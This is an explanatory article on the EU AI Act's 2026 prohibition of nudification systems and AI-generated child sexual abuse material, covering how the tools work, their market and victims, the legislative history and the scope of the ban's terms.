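# The EU AI Act's ban on AI nudification systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material

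## What nudification systems are and how the AI Act works

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both prohibitions come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies may no longer offer such systems in the EU, and Kitson reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) that they need adequate technical safeguards against the creation of this material.

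The best-known targets of the ban are nudification systems, which turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual one. The press also calls them "nudify apps" or "nudifiers". The regulation's term for their output is "non-consensual intimate material", which also covers video and audio.

### From an ordinary portrait to a fake nude

Nudification systems usually take a single photograph as input. Köver wrote in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that on a typical site, an email address is enough to sign up, the first few pictures are free, and an ordinary portrait is sufficient.

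Nudification systems use an image model, a program that has learned from an enormous collection of pictures how things usually look, including how light falls on skin and how a body of a given build looks in a given pose. Most current image models are diffusion models, which start with random visual noise and remove it in many small steps, each bringing the picture closer to something that fits the input. In a nudification system, the input is a photograph of a person, which determines the face, the pose and the outline of the body. The model generates the rest from what it learned from its training pictures. According to Euronews (2026), the apps analyse the contours of a clothed person and render a synthetic naked body in their place within seconds.

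The system generates a body based on what the model has learned about other people's bodies and joins it to a real person's face. The result is a guess, because the camera never recorded what was under the clothes and no software can recover it. People can therefore be targeted even if they have never posed for an intimate picture.

The output comes in several forms. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 items from an anonymous online forum over 41 days in early 2026. In 56% of them, AI had generated a complete sexual scene around the person. About 10% were real photographs in which only the clothed area had changed, while the face and the room stayed authentic. A general detector of AI images tended to miss these partial edits, and the researchers had to train a second one to find them. The remaining 34% were videos, mostly five to eight seconds long.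 (They did not check every video, but in a random sample of 200 more than 98% were AI-made sexual content.)

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that nudification tools are typically built on general-purpose image models that anyone can download. These models are trained on huge collections of images scraped from the web, which contain pornography, intimate pictures of people who did not consent to their use and, in some cases, CSAM. One early undressing tool worked only on female bodies because its makers had trained it only on images of them.

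### The trade before the ban

In the newest count, the same Institute for Strategic Dialogue project identified 181 websites that could turn an uploaded picture of a real person into a sexual one. Together they drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest site drew more than 9 million. In 2023 the network-analysis firm Graphika had counted 24 million visitors in a month across 34 providers. The two figures are not fully comparable because the newer one includes face-swap sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards. It also covers only websites that an ordinary search turns up, so it excludes, for example, the pictures that users of the social network X made with its chatbot Grok around the turn of the year.

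Use of phone apps is harder to estimate. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found over 100 nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores, and Euronews puts worldwide downloads of "deepfake porn apps" at more than 705 million. Downloads are weak evidence of use, though, and one person can account for several. By June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue no longer found such apps in either store with search terms that had worked in March.

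Nudification services earn little for the size of their audience. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos) reviewed 85 websites and put the trade's turnover at up to $36 million a year as of July 2025, which the outlet Indicator believed was the first such estimate. That is less than a dollar a year for each of the 40 million monthly visitors, though the comparison is rough because the samples and dates differ. Low prices are part of the reason. Some services charge as little as a dollar a picture, and subscriptions run from about $10 to $20 a month. Most visitors probably used only the free pictures. The money was still enough to keep the business growing. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report (Patane, 2026), found that services continued to multiply and adapt, motivated by profit.

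These businesses also relied on ordinary suppliers. Lakatos found signs in the source code that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

### Who the victims are and what happens to them

Most victims are women and girls. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *How intimate image abuse predominantly affects women in the UK* (2026) reports that 84% of the people who had synthetic sexual images of them shared identified as female. SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, reported a higher share, 98.9%, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*, but that figure counts images rather than people and covers every kind of intimate image, real or fake.

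Victims are no longer mainly famous. In the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, 55.8% of items showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that increase may be due to where researchers had looked before, since one much-studied older site allowed only celebrities as targets. Even so, requests for pictures of private individuals outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

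It is much less certain how many people this has happened to. The broadest estimate for children, from UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), is that it happened to at least 1.2 million in 11 countries within a year, and to one child in 25 in some of those countries. UNICEF projected this from household surveys of about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) found a much higher rate among 557 American teenagers, 36.3% of whom reported that someone had made an AI nude of them without permission. Boys and girls differed little on most questions. An earlier survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, with an older age range, had found 6%. The 36.3% figure needs caution because only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part, and more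 than half of the teenagers said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves. The survey may therefore have attracted families already familiar with the subject.

According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, British children made 420 reports to helplines in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may not have been made with AI.

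*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence of what victims experience. It reports interviews with 15 Australian adults who had been victims of sexualised deepfakes and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to make or share them. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and heavy drinking, and some withdrew from social media and from friends. Much of this resembles what people go through when someone leaks a real intimate picture, but victims of fakes have the added burden of proving that the picture isn't of them. "How do I prove that's not me?" asked one woman, who dreaded explaining herself to a police officer. Another found that her manager had followed a fake pornographic account in her name and thought it was her side job.

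The perpetrators mostly talked about how easy it was. One had searched the web, clicked on a result and put a picture in. Several thought it was a joke and did not expect the woman to find out. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest why a legislator might target the tool as well as its users. People who act on impulse may not act at all if the tool is harder to reach.

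### Risk tiers and the list of bans

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI systems according to the harm they can do. Most systems, such as spam filters, have almost no obligations. Chatbots and image generators must be transparent, so that people can find out when they are dealing with a machine or artificial content. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight before they reach the market. Article 5 bans certain practices outright.

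The Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act's list of bans but postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The day the new bans began was also a transparency deadline for generative AI systems already on sale before August 2026, which must now mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). This duty is separate from the ban, so labelling a non-consensual nude does not make it lawful.

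Article 5 already contained eight prohibited practices, which have applied since February 2025, as Faisal noted in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). They are:

- harmful manipulation or deception
- the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- the prediction of crimes from a person's profile alone
- the mass scraping of faces to build recognition databases
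- emotion recognition at work and in schools
- the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

Most of these concern ways of judging, sorting or watching people, while the new entries concern what a system produces. They are labelled (ba), for non-consensual intimate material, and (bb), for CSAM, because the legislators inserted them after point (b) without relettering the others.

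### Providers, deployers, systems and models

Under both new points, it can be unlawful to place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The Act defines "placing on the market", "putting into service" and the people it holds responsible.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under their own name. The company behind a nudification website is a provider even if it did not train the underlying model. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency that makes pictures with an image generator is a deployer. Because of the exception for personal use, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is subject to criminal law instead of the Act's rules for deployers.

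Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. Offering the first pictures for free therefore does not exempt a site from the Act. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use. It also covers a company that builds a system for its own use and starts using it in the EU.

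The last distinction is between a model and a system. A model is a large collection of numbers, learned in training, that turns an input into an output. It becomes a system when someone adds the parts that let people use it, such as a website with an upload button, along with any filters that block certain requests. The same general-purpose model can be used in thousands of systems, including a photo editor with strict filters and a nudification site with none. The new bans are in Article 5, which prohibits systems, and not in the Act's separate chapter on the duties of general-purpose AI model developers.

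### Articles and recitals

In an EU regulation, numbered recitals come before the articles. Legislators use the recitals to give their reasons and explain what they meant. The articles are the law itself, and they tend to use "shall" where recitals use "should".

The difference matters more than usual for this ban because much of the detail is in recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus. Point (ba) mentions "intimate parts" without defining the term, but the recital lists what it covers. The article also requires some providers to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the recital explains when a safeguard is adequate.

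Courts use recitals to interpret articles, and a recital can settle what a vague article means. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions.

Recital 12 may be hard to reconcile with that rule. Point (ba) requires the explicit consent of the person shown and has no exception for patients who cannot give it. According to the recital, doctors may still use AI to generate nude depictions of such a patient for diagnosis or treatment in exceptional cases, such as an emergency. Few people would want a court to rule against the doctors, but a hospital could not be sure from the article's wording alone that this use is lawful.

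## How the ban entered the Act

The European Commission did not propose the ban. Its draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 19 November 2025, was meant to make the AI Act easier and cheaper to comply with. (An "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once.) *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the main changes. The Commission wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems, end companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and give mid-sized firms the simplified paperwork already open to small ones. Providers who judged that a system was not high-risk would no longer have had to register it in an EU database. None of the main changes concerned the prohibitions in Article 5.

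The Commission estimated the savings at up to €429.5 million a year. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical.

The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, can each amend a Commission proposal, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text. They usually settle their differences in three-way meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. The Council and Parliament added the ban through amendments, following a scandal that began about a month after the Commission made its proposal.

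### The Grok images

From late December 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Some also tried to use it to unblur protected pictures of abuse survivors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026).

Belga News Agency's *EU member states support ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes* and The Record both put the number of images in the millions. The figure is round and neither source gives a method for it, so it indicates little more than the scale. It does not show how many different people the images depicted or how many of those people were children.

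In January X declared a "zero-tolerance" policy towards sexualised deepfakes of women and children, and introduced measures that it said would end them, Belga News Agency reported. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely, and national investigations followed in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

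Grok was harder to legislate for than the nudification websites because it was a general-purpose chatbot, and a ban on purpose-built undressing tools would not have covered it. But a rule broad enough to cover Grok would also apply to every other general image generator, and a determined user can probably get most of them to produce a forbidden picture. Anyone drafting a ban therefore had to decide how much a company must do to prevent misuse.

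### From a Spanish proposal to two drafts

Spain proposed the ban in January in response to the Grok images, and France supported it, according to the Spanish government's account, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that Ireland and Slovenia were also in favour by 4 February. Support was growing in Parliament too, but Bertuzzi warned that legal constraints might prevent new prohibitions from being added to the package, which the Commission had proposed as a way to simplify the Act rather than add to it.

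France and Spain each drafted a new paragraph for Article 5. The two texts are broadly similar and appear in a Council working document of 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views that other governments gave later that month. Ireland supported a ban on both non-consensual intimate content and CSAM, but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia favoured a ban but worried about duplicating existing EU law. Belgium backed the aim as long as it did not delay the rest of the package, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers' opinion. Finland opposed any addition that could complicate and delay the law, citing new prohibited practices as an example.

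Finland was concerned about timing. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explained that the original rules for high-risk systems would begin to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the Digital Omnibus became law first. Governments that wanted the delay therefore needed a quick agreement, which gave leverage to any group of governments willing to start a long dispute.

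France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole proposal unless it included the ban, The Next Web reported. The threat was serious because four governments can block a law of this kind in the Council if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and these four represent well over 40%. The Council added the ban to its draft at the last minute, on 10 March, and the member states' ambassadors agreed on the full text on 13 March.

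Parliament acted almost at once. Its co-rapporteurs, the two members steering the file, were Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, for the civil liberties committee, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, for the internal market committee. On 11 March they and the other groups' negotiators added a ban to their own compromise text, "following the example of the Council", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. The two committees approved the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that the first trilogue took place the same day.

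Also on 11 March, the Commission confirmed in a letter to a member of Parliament that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not ban AI systems capable of generating CSAM or sexual deepfakes. The Next Web says this admission gave the amendment its political impetus. But by the outlet's own dates, the Council had added the ban a day earlier, so the letter can't have prompted that step. The letter did remove the obvious objection that the Act already covered the problem.

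Several politicians have since taken credit. The Spanish government presents the ban as its own proposal. The Irish minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, called Ireland "a strong and determined advocate", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). McNamara described the ban as "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The dates suggest that the governments, led by Spain and France, were the first to write the ban into a negotiating text, although it already had supporters in Parliament by early February.

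### How the wording changed

Parliament's draft would have banned AI systems that alter or generate "realistic images or videos" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, according to the amendment text quoted in Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026). In its summary, published in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament said the ban would not apply to systems with "effective safety measures" that prevent users from creating such images.

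The Council's draft also covered child sexual abuse material. Lawyers who compared the two texts disagree on whether Parliament's draft did. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes both drafts as covering it, whereas Slaughter and May present it as the Council's addition. Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, mentions only images made without consent, which supports Slaughter and May's account.

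The table compares the two drafts with the law as signed, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Council, 13 March | Parliament, 26 March | Final text, 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate content made without consent | Realistic images or videos of an identifiable person | Realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person |
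| Consent | Its absence triggers the ban | Its absence triggers the ban | Must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit |
| CSAM | Covered | Absent from Parliament's summary | Covered separately, in point (bb) |
| Systems not designed for such material | Banned if misuse is reasonably foreseeable and guardrails are insufficient (A&O Shearman) | Exempt if they have "effective safety measures" | Banned if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are not "reasonable and adequate" |

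The wording on safeguards changed most. Parliament's draft exempted companies whose safeguards were "effective", but it did not settle whether a safeguard had to work every time. If a company's image generator refused almost every request for a nude of a real person but one user got around the filter, someone could argue that the filter was not effective and that the company had lost its exemption. The company could answer that a filter is effective if it nearly always works.

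The final text instead requires safeguards to be "reasonable and adequate", which allows for what a company can realistically do. But they must also "reliably prevent" the prohibited output and correct misuse that the company observes or others report to it.

Parliament had also structured the ban differently, as a general ban with an exemption for well-protected systems. In the final text, a provider whose system has another purpose breaks the law only if the prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical modification, and adequate safeguards are missing. The lack of safeguards is now part of the definition of the infringement. This may affect who has to prove what, since normally a company must show that it qualifies for an exemption, while an authority must prove each part of an infringement.

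The safeguards wording in the article does not protect a system intended to produce such material. The final text also distinguishes companies that use a system from companies that supply it. According to Slaughter and May, Parliament's exemption extended to users who had put effective measures in place. Under the adopted law, a deployer who sets out to make prohibited material breaks the ban however good the system's safeguards are.

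Some of these changes match what campaigners had asked for. In April, during the negotiations, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get past a safeguard. It therefore wanted providers to be liable only if they had failed to take adequate measures. If someone else removes a model's protections and builds a new system on it, AlgorithmWatch argued, the ban should apply to the new system. It also wanted a precise definition of consent, and its own definition is close to the one in the final text.

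Their influence is hard to judge because, according to A&O Shearman, the March drafts already referred to insufficient guardrails. They also wanted every app that edits pictures of real people to obtain those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire, but in the final law only recital 12 deals with collecting consent, and only for systems intended to produce intimate material.

### The agreement of 7 May and the final votes

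The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. A&O Shearman had predicted at the start of the talks that the ban was "highly likely to remain", with perhaps some alignment of scope and exemptions. The hardest argument was instead about how far the AI Act should apply to machinery and other products that already have their own safety laws. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights and eight other organisations, calls the exception for machinery the "central political battleground" of the final negotiations and attributes it partly to pressure from Germany, which had also pressed for the ban.

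The remaining steps went quickly:

- **16 June:** Parliament approved the agreed text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as European Parliament's *AI Act*, its press release on the vote, records.
- **29 June:** The Council gave its approval.
- **8 July:** The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.
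- **24 July:** The EU published it in its Official Journal.
- **27 July:** It entered into force, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported, six days before the August deadline that had driven the timetable.
- **2 December:** The two prohibitions began to apply.

Companies had from July to December to bring their systems into line. The ban began to apply just over a year after the Commission's proposal and less than eleven months after Spain's initiative.

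### The ban and the delayed high-risk rules

The law that added the ban also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in education or border control, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

According to recital 40, the technical standards and guidance that companies need were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The Commission had wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that such support was ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Niestadt notes that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had also requested fixed dates. The people whom these systems assess in the meantime bear the consequences of the delay. EDRi also warns that companies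 have a reason to launch early, since a system on the market before the deadline may escape the full requirements unless its provider substantially modifies it.

In the June debate, McNamara, the rapporteur, described the outcome as a kind of exchange. The law extended "certain timelines", he said, while keeping the Act's architecture and "strengthening protections where possible", and he named the nudification ban as one of the results. Kokalari emphasised the delay, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", and mentioned the ban on CSAM systems last.

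EDRi and its co-signatories think the ban helped win support for the rest of the package. They accept that the harms are "real and severe", but object to a headline ban that makes "a broader deregulatory package appear rights-protective". They also object to the procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for an annual review of the list of prohibited practices, after which the Commission can propose additions. That route would have left time to consult the people affected and consider other gaps, such as emotion recognition in policing and migration, or the export of systems that companies may not sell in the EU. Instead, the signatories argue, legislators rushed through two new prohibitions in a package that weakened other safeguards.

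The way officials presented the deal gives some support to this. The headline of the European Commission's announcement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), paired simpler rules "to boost innovation" with a ban "to protect citizens". The threat by the four governments also suggests that, without the ban, the delay might not have got through the Council in time.

But the delay had broad support. The Commission proposed it before the Grok scandal, and in March both the Council and Parliament settled on the same dates. Finland even saw new prohibitions as a danger to the timetable. More plausibly, supporters of the ban used the urgency of the delay to get the ban into law quickly. EDRi's complaint could still be right, because a ban added for good reasons can also make the package look better than it is.

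The case for the ban is independent of the delay. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann pointed out that the Digital Services Act mainly deals with how such images spread on platforms, and that national criminal laws vary widely. Neither does much about the companies that supply the tools. The legislators gave similar reasons in recitals 10 and 11, citing the widespread use of these systems and an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition. They fitted the new prohibition into a law about simplification by arguing that it clarifies what providers and deployers must do and so addresses "implementation challenges".

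AlgorithmWatch welcomed the ban in April, but in June it joined EDRi in urging members of Parliament to reject the whole law. Members who shared this position could not vote for the ban and against the rest of the law, because the final vote was on the agreed text as a whole. That may account for some of the 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March, though the machinery exception, which had also been added by then, may account for some too.

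## Which intimate images, videos and audio are covered

Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. In both cases, the ban applies only if the person has not consented. A cruel or degrading picture can fall outside the ban if it lacks just one of these elements. The article defines almost none of its terms, so most of the detail comes from recital 12 of the EU regulation.

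### A realistic depiction of an identifiable person

Under recital 12, a depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears "in a credible real-life manner", whatever the setting. A photorealistic nude of a television presenter standing on the Moon counts as realistic, even though nobody would believe the scene happened.

The depiction does not have to match the person's actual body or voice. Otherwise, a company might have argued that a generated nude was not a realistic depiction of anyone because the woman in the original photograph looks different undressed.

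The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body, such as caricatures. The physical impossibility criterion can be hard to apply, because image models make anatomical mistakes. Read literally, the exclusion could cover a photorealistic nude with six fingers on one hand. It would be odd for such a mistake to exempt an otherwise realistic image, so a court would probably ask whether the body as a whole looks real.

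The person must also be an "identifiable natural person", meaning a real person whom someone can recognise. Neither the article nor the recital explains what makes someone identifiable. Courts will probably look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which indirect clues such as a name or a physical feature can be enough. On that reading, a picture without a face could still count if a caption or tattoo identifies the woman. A wholly invented person is not identifiable, but a figure closely modelled on a real woman should count as a depiction of her, whether or not the user typed her name.

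### Intimate parts, sexual activity and sound

Recital 12 lists the intimate parts:

- the genitals
- the pubic area
- the anus
- exposed buttocks
- exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae

The word "notably" comes before the list, so a court could in theory add to it. The list does not include a man's bare chest. Buttocks and breasts count only when exposed, so a picture of someone in a tight dress is outside the ban. The recital does not make clear whether body parts visible through sheer fabric count as exposed.

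"Sexually explicit activities" is not defined in either place. It is an alternative to nudity, so the ban covers a realistic video of a colleague apparently having sex under a blanket, even if no intimate part is visible, as well as an ordinary, non-sexual standing nude. Cases in between are uncertain, such as a picture of a real person in underwear in a suggestive pose. A pose is not obviously an activity, and "explicit" suggests that a hint of sex is not enough.

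The ban covers audio only if it depicts sexual activity, since a sound recording cannot show a body. For audio, the ban mainly targets voice cloning, in which a system learns someone's voice from a sample and generates new sounds or words in that voice. The ban covers a fake recording of a real person having sex even if the clone is imperfect. It is less clear whether it covers a cloned voice that only reads out an erotic story, because the person seems to be reading rather than taking part in sexual activity.

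The legislators also left "similar material" undefined. It could plausibly include a three-dimensional model or a virtual-reality scene. Written sexual stories about a real person are probably not covered, because they are hard to describe as similar to images, video or sound.

### When an edit counts as manipulation

Many systems edit existing pictures, some of which are already intimate. Under Article 5(1b), an edit to an intimate picture falls under the ban only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Recital 12 gives examples of edits that do neither: changing the background, adding a text heading, and adjusting the contrast or brightness. Jarovsky points out that this rule concerns systems that do not involve children.

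The AI Act's ban covers removing a black bar from someone's genitals, because this increases exposure. It also covers turning a nude portrait into a video of a sexual act, because the original showed no such act. But the ban depends only on what the picture reveals. It would not apply if someone took a genuine nude photograph of an ex-partner and used AI to move the scene to the ex-partner's workplace and add a humiliating caption. The harm in that case comes from using and sharing a real picture, which is a matter for other laws.

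Face swaps expose a weakness in the drafting. If a system replaces the performer's face in a pornographic video with that of a real woman who had no part in it, the video shows the same amount of nudity and the same sexual act as before. Read literally, Article 5(1b) would therefore allow the edit, even though face-swap sites are part of the trade that the ban is meant to stop.

That reading is unlikely to succeed. The ban covers generating material as well as manipulating it, and the swap generates a new sexual video of a woman who was not in the original. It also increases her exposure, since the original did not show her at all. Recital 12 says the exception is for "mere enhancement", which hardly describes putting a different person in the picture. Still, a defence lawyer could make the argument, and a few more words in the article would have prevented it.

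### What valid consent requires

The ban does not cover consensual intimate material, but consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The first four requirements match the GDPR's definition of consent. The fifth is a stricter standard that the GDPR sets for sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or sex life.

Consent is not free if a partner or employer has put pressure on the person. It is specific if it relates to a particular use, so agreeing to one picture does not cover a later video. It is informed if the person knows what the system will make and who will receive it. Silence does not count as unambiguous consent. Explicit consent also requires the person to state their agreement, for example in a signed or recorded statement, so a company cannot infer it from their handing over a photograph.

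The article also requires consent "for that generation or manipulation". Someone who posted holiday pictures or posed naked for a photographer has not thereby agreed to let AI make nude images of them.

The consent must come from the person in the picture. If the uploader only ticks a box to confirm that they have permission, this doesn't establish consent, because an abuser can tick it falsely.

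### Systems meant for consensual nudes

A tool sold to adults for making nude images of themselves is not intended to produce non-consensual material, so its intended purpose does not make it unlawful. But any provider can foresee that users could upload photographs of other people, so the provider needs adequate safeguards. Under recital 12, the safeguards for a system intended for intimate material should enable "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person".

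To collect and demonstrate consent, a provider has to obtain the depicted person's agreement before the system makes the picture and keep enough evidence to satisfy an authority afterwards. The recital doesn't prescribe a method, but a provider might, for example, ask the user for a live selfie, check that it matches the person in the uploaded photograph, describe the picture the system is about to make, ask for consent, and store the answer with the date. If the photograph shows someone else, or two people, the provider would have to contact each person it does not already know.

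All of this must comply with the GDPR, which makes it harder. Software that establishes identity by comparing faces processes biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects. People can also withdraw their consent at any time, so the provider needs a way to stop making further pictures of them. It also has to keep its records secure, since leaking a database of people who asked for nude images of themselves would itself cause serious harm.

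A provider that runs its system through a website can add a check before users upload anything, but one that publishes software for people to run on their own computers has no such control once they have downloaded it. This may be why the recital refers to the means of distributing the system as well as to its design.

### Six cases

The table applies these rules to six cases.

| Case | Result | Reason |
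|---|---|---|
| A system changes a real person's office clothes to a swimsuit | Usually outside | The picture reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity |
| A photorealistic nude shows an invented person | Outside | Nobody is identifiable |
| A cartoon shows a real politician naked | Outside | The body is not realistic |
| A cloned voice makes a real person seem to be having sex | Inside, unless the person consented | The ban covers audio, and the recording depicts sexual activity |
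| Someone uses AI to brighten an existing nude photograph | Outside | The edit does not increase exposure |
| A surgeon shows a consenting patient how their body may look after an operation | Outside | The patient has consented explicitly |

The surgeon's case depends on consent because the simulation depicts a real patient. An anatomical model that depicts no particular person would be outside the ban even without consent. A simulation of a patient who could have consented but had not would fall within the wording of point (ba), even if the surgeon had a good medical reason for making it. The recital's exception for patients who cannot consent would not apply.

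"Outside" means only that point (ba) does not apply. A person who shares the brightened photograph without permission may still be committing a crime.

### Swimsuits and the Grok pictures

The exclusion that matters most in practice concerns swimwear and underwear. Recital 12 leaves out realistic pictures of partly nude people as long as they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so a system that puts a real woman in a bikini or underwear without asking her is outside the ban. The exclusion does not extend to thongs, because exposed buttocks are on the list of intimate parts. The recital does not specify how much skin has to show.

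One likely reason for this line is that a ban on swimsuit edits could have covered swimwear shops' try-on applications, which show customers how a garment would look on them. The recital mentions such applications. The legislators could have allowed them with the customer's consent and banned other swimsuit edits, as they did for nudity, but they did not.

It is hard to know how many of the Grok images the ban would have covered. In written testimony to Minnesota's legislature, the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN cited a study of the first 11 days of a new image-editing tool on a "prominent social media site", which estimated that 65% of the pictures, or about 3 million, were photorealistic sexualised images, a rate of 190 a minute. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted the testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).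 The office's press release, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), repeats the 3 million figure and identifies the tool as Grok.

"Sexualised" is a much wider category than the one in point (ba). Neither document separates pictures of bare intimate parts from pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so they don't show what share the ban would have covered. If half showed only swimwear or underwear, to take an arbitrary figure, the ban would not have covered about 1.5 million pictures made in 11 days. Filters may also affect the share, since a chatbot that blocks nudity but allows bikinis will mostly produce pictures that the ban does not cover.

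An estimated 23,000 of the pictures appeared to depict children. Those come under point (bb), which has its own definition.

The gap is significant for adults. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake picture of her in lingerie may feel much the same humiliation as if it were a fake nude. The legislators drew a line that is fairly easy to apply, but it leaves her without help from this particular ban.

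### The free-expression objection

Critics' most practical worry about bans on nudification tools is that companies may refuse far more than the law requires. A provider can be fined for letting a prohibited picture through, but refusing a lawful one risks only annoying a customer. An image generator often can't determine from a prompt and a photograph whether a face belongs to a real person, or whether that person has agreed. The easiest solution is to refuse all nudity, which would deprive artists, sex educators and breast-cancer charities of a tool that the law allows them to use.

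A second difficulty is that point (ba) contains no exception for art, satire or journalism, although the AI Act makes allowances for them elsewhere. Article 50 requires people to disclose deepfakes, but evidently artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Under point (ba), a professional satirist can lawfully use AI to make a photorealistic image of a naked prime minister only with the prime minister's explicit consent.

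The consent rules also raise a privacy objection. To prove that the right person consented, a provider has to identify that person, so adults who want to make lawful sexual images of themselves may have to give up their anonymity to a company they have little reason to trust.

In recital 14, the legislators responded to the general objection. They accepted that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and information and the freedom to conduct a business, both protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They considered this justified because the bans protect other Charter rights, including human dignity, private life, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child. They also called the bans "closely tailored". The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, applies only to uses that increase nudity or explicitness, and excludes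 anything the person has agreed to. Providers of general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

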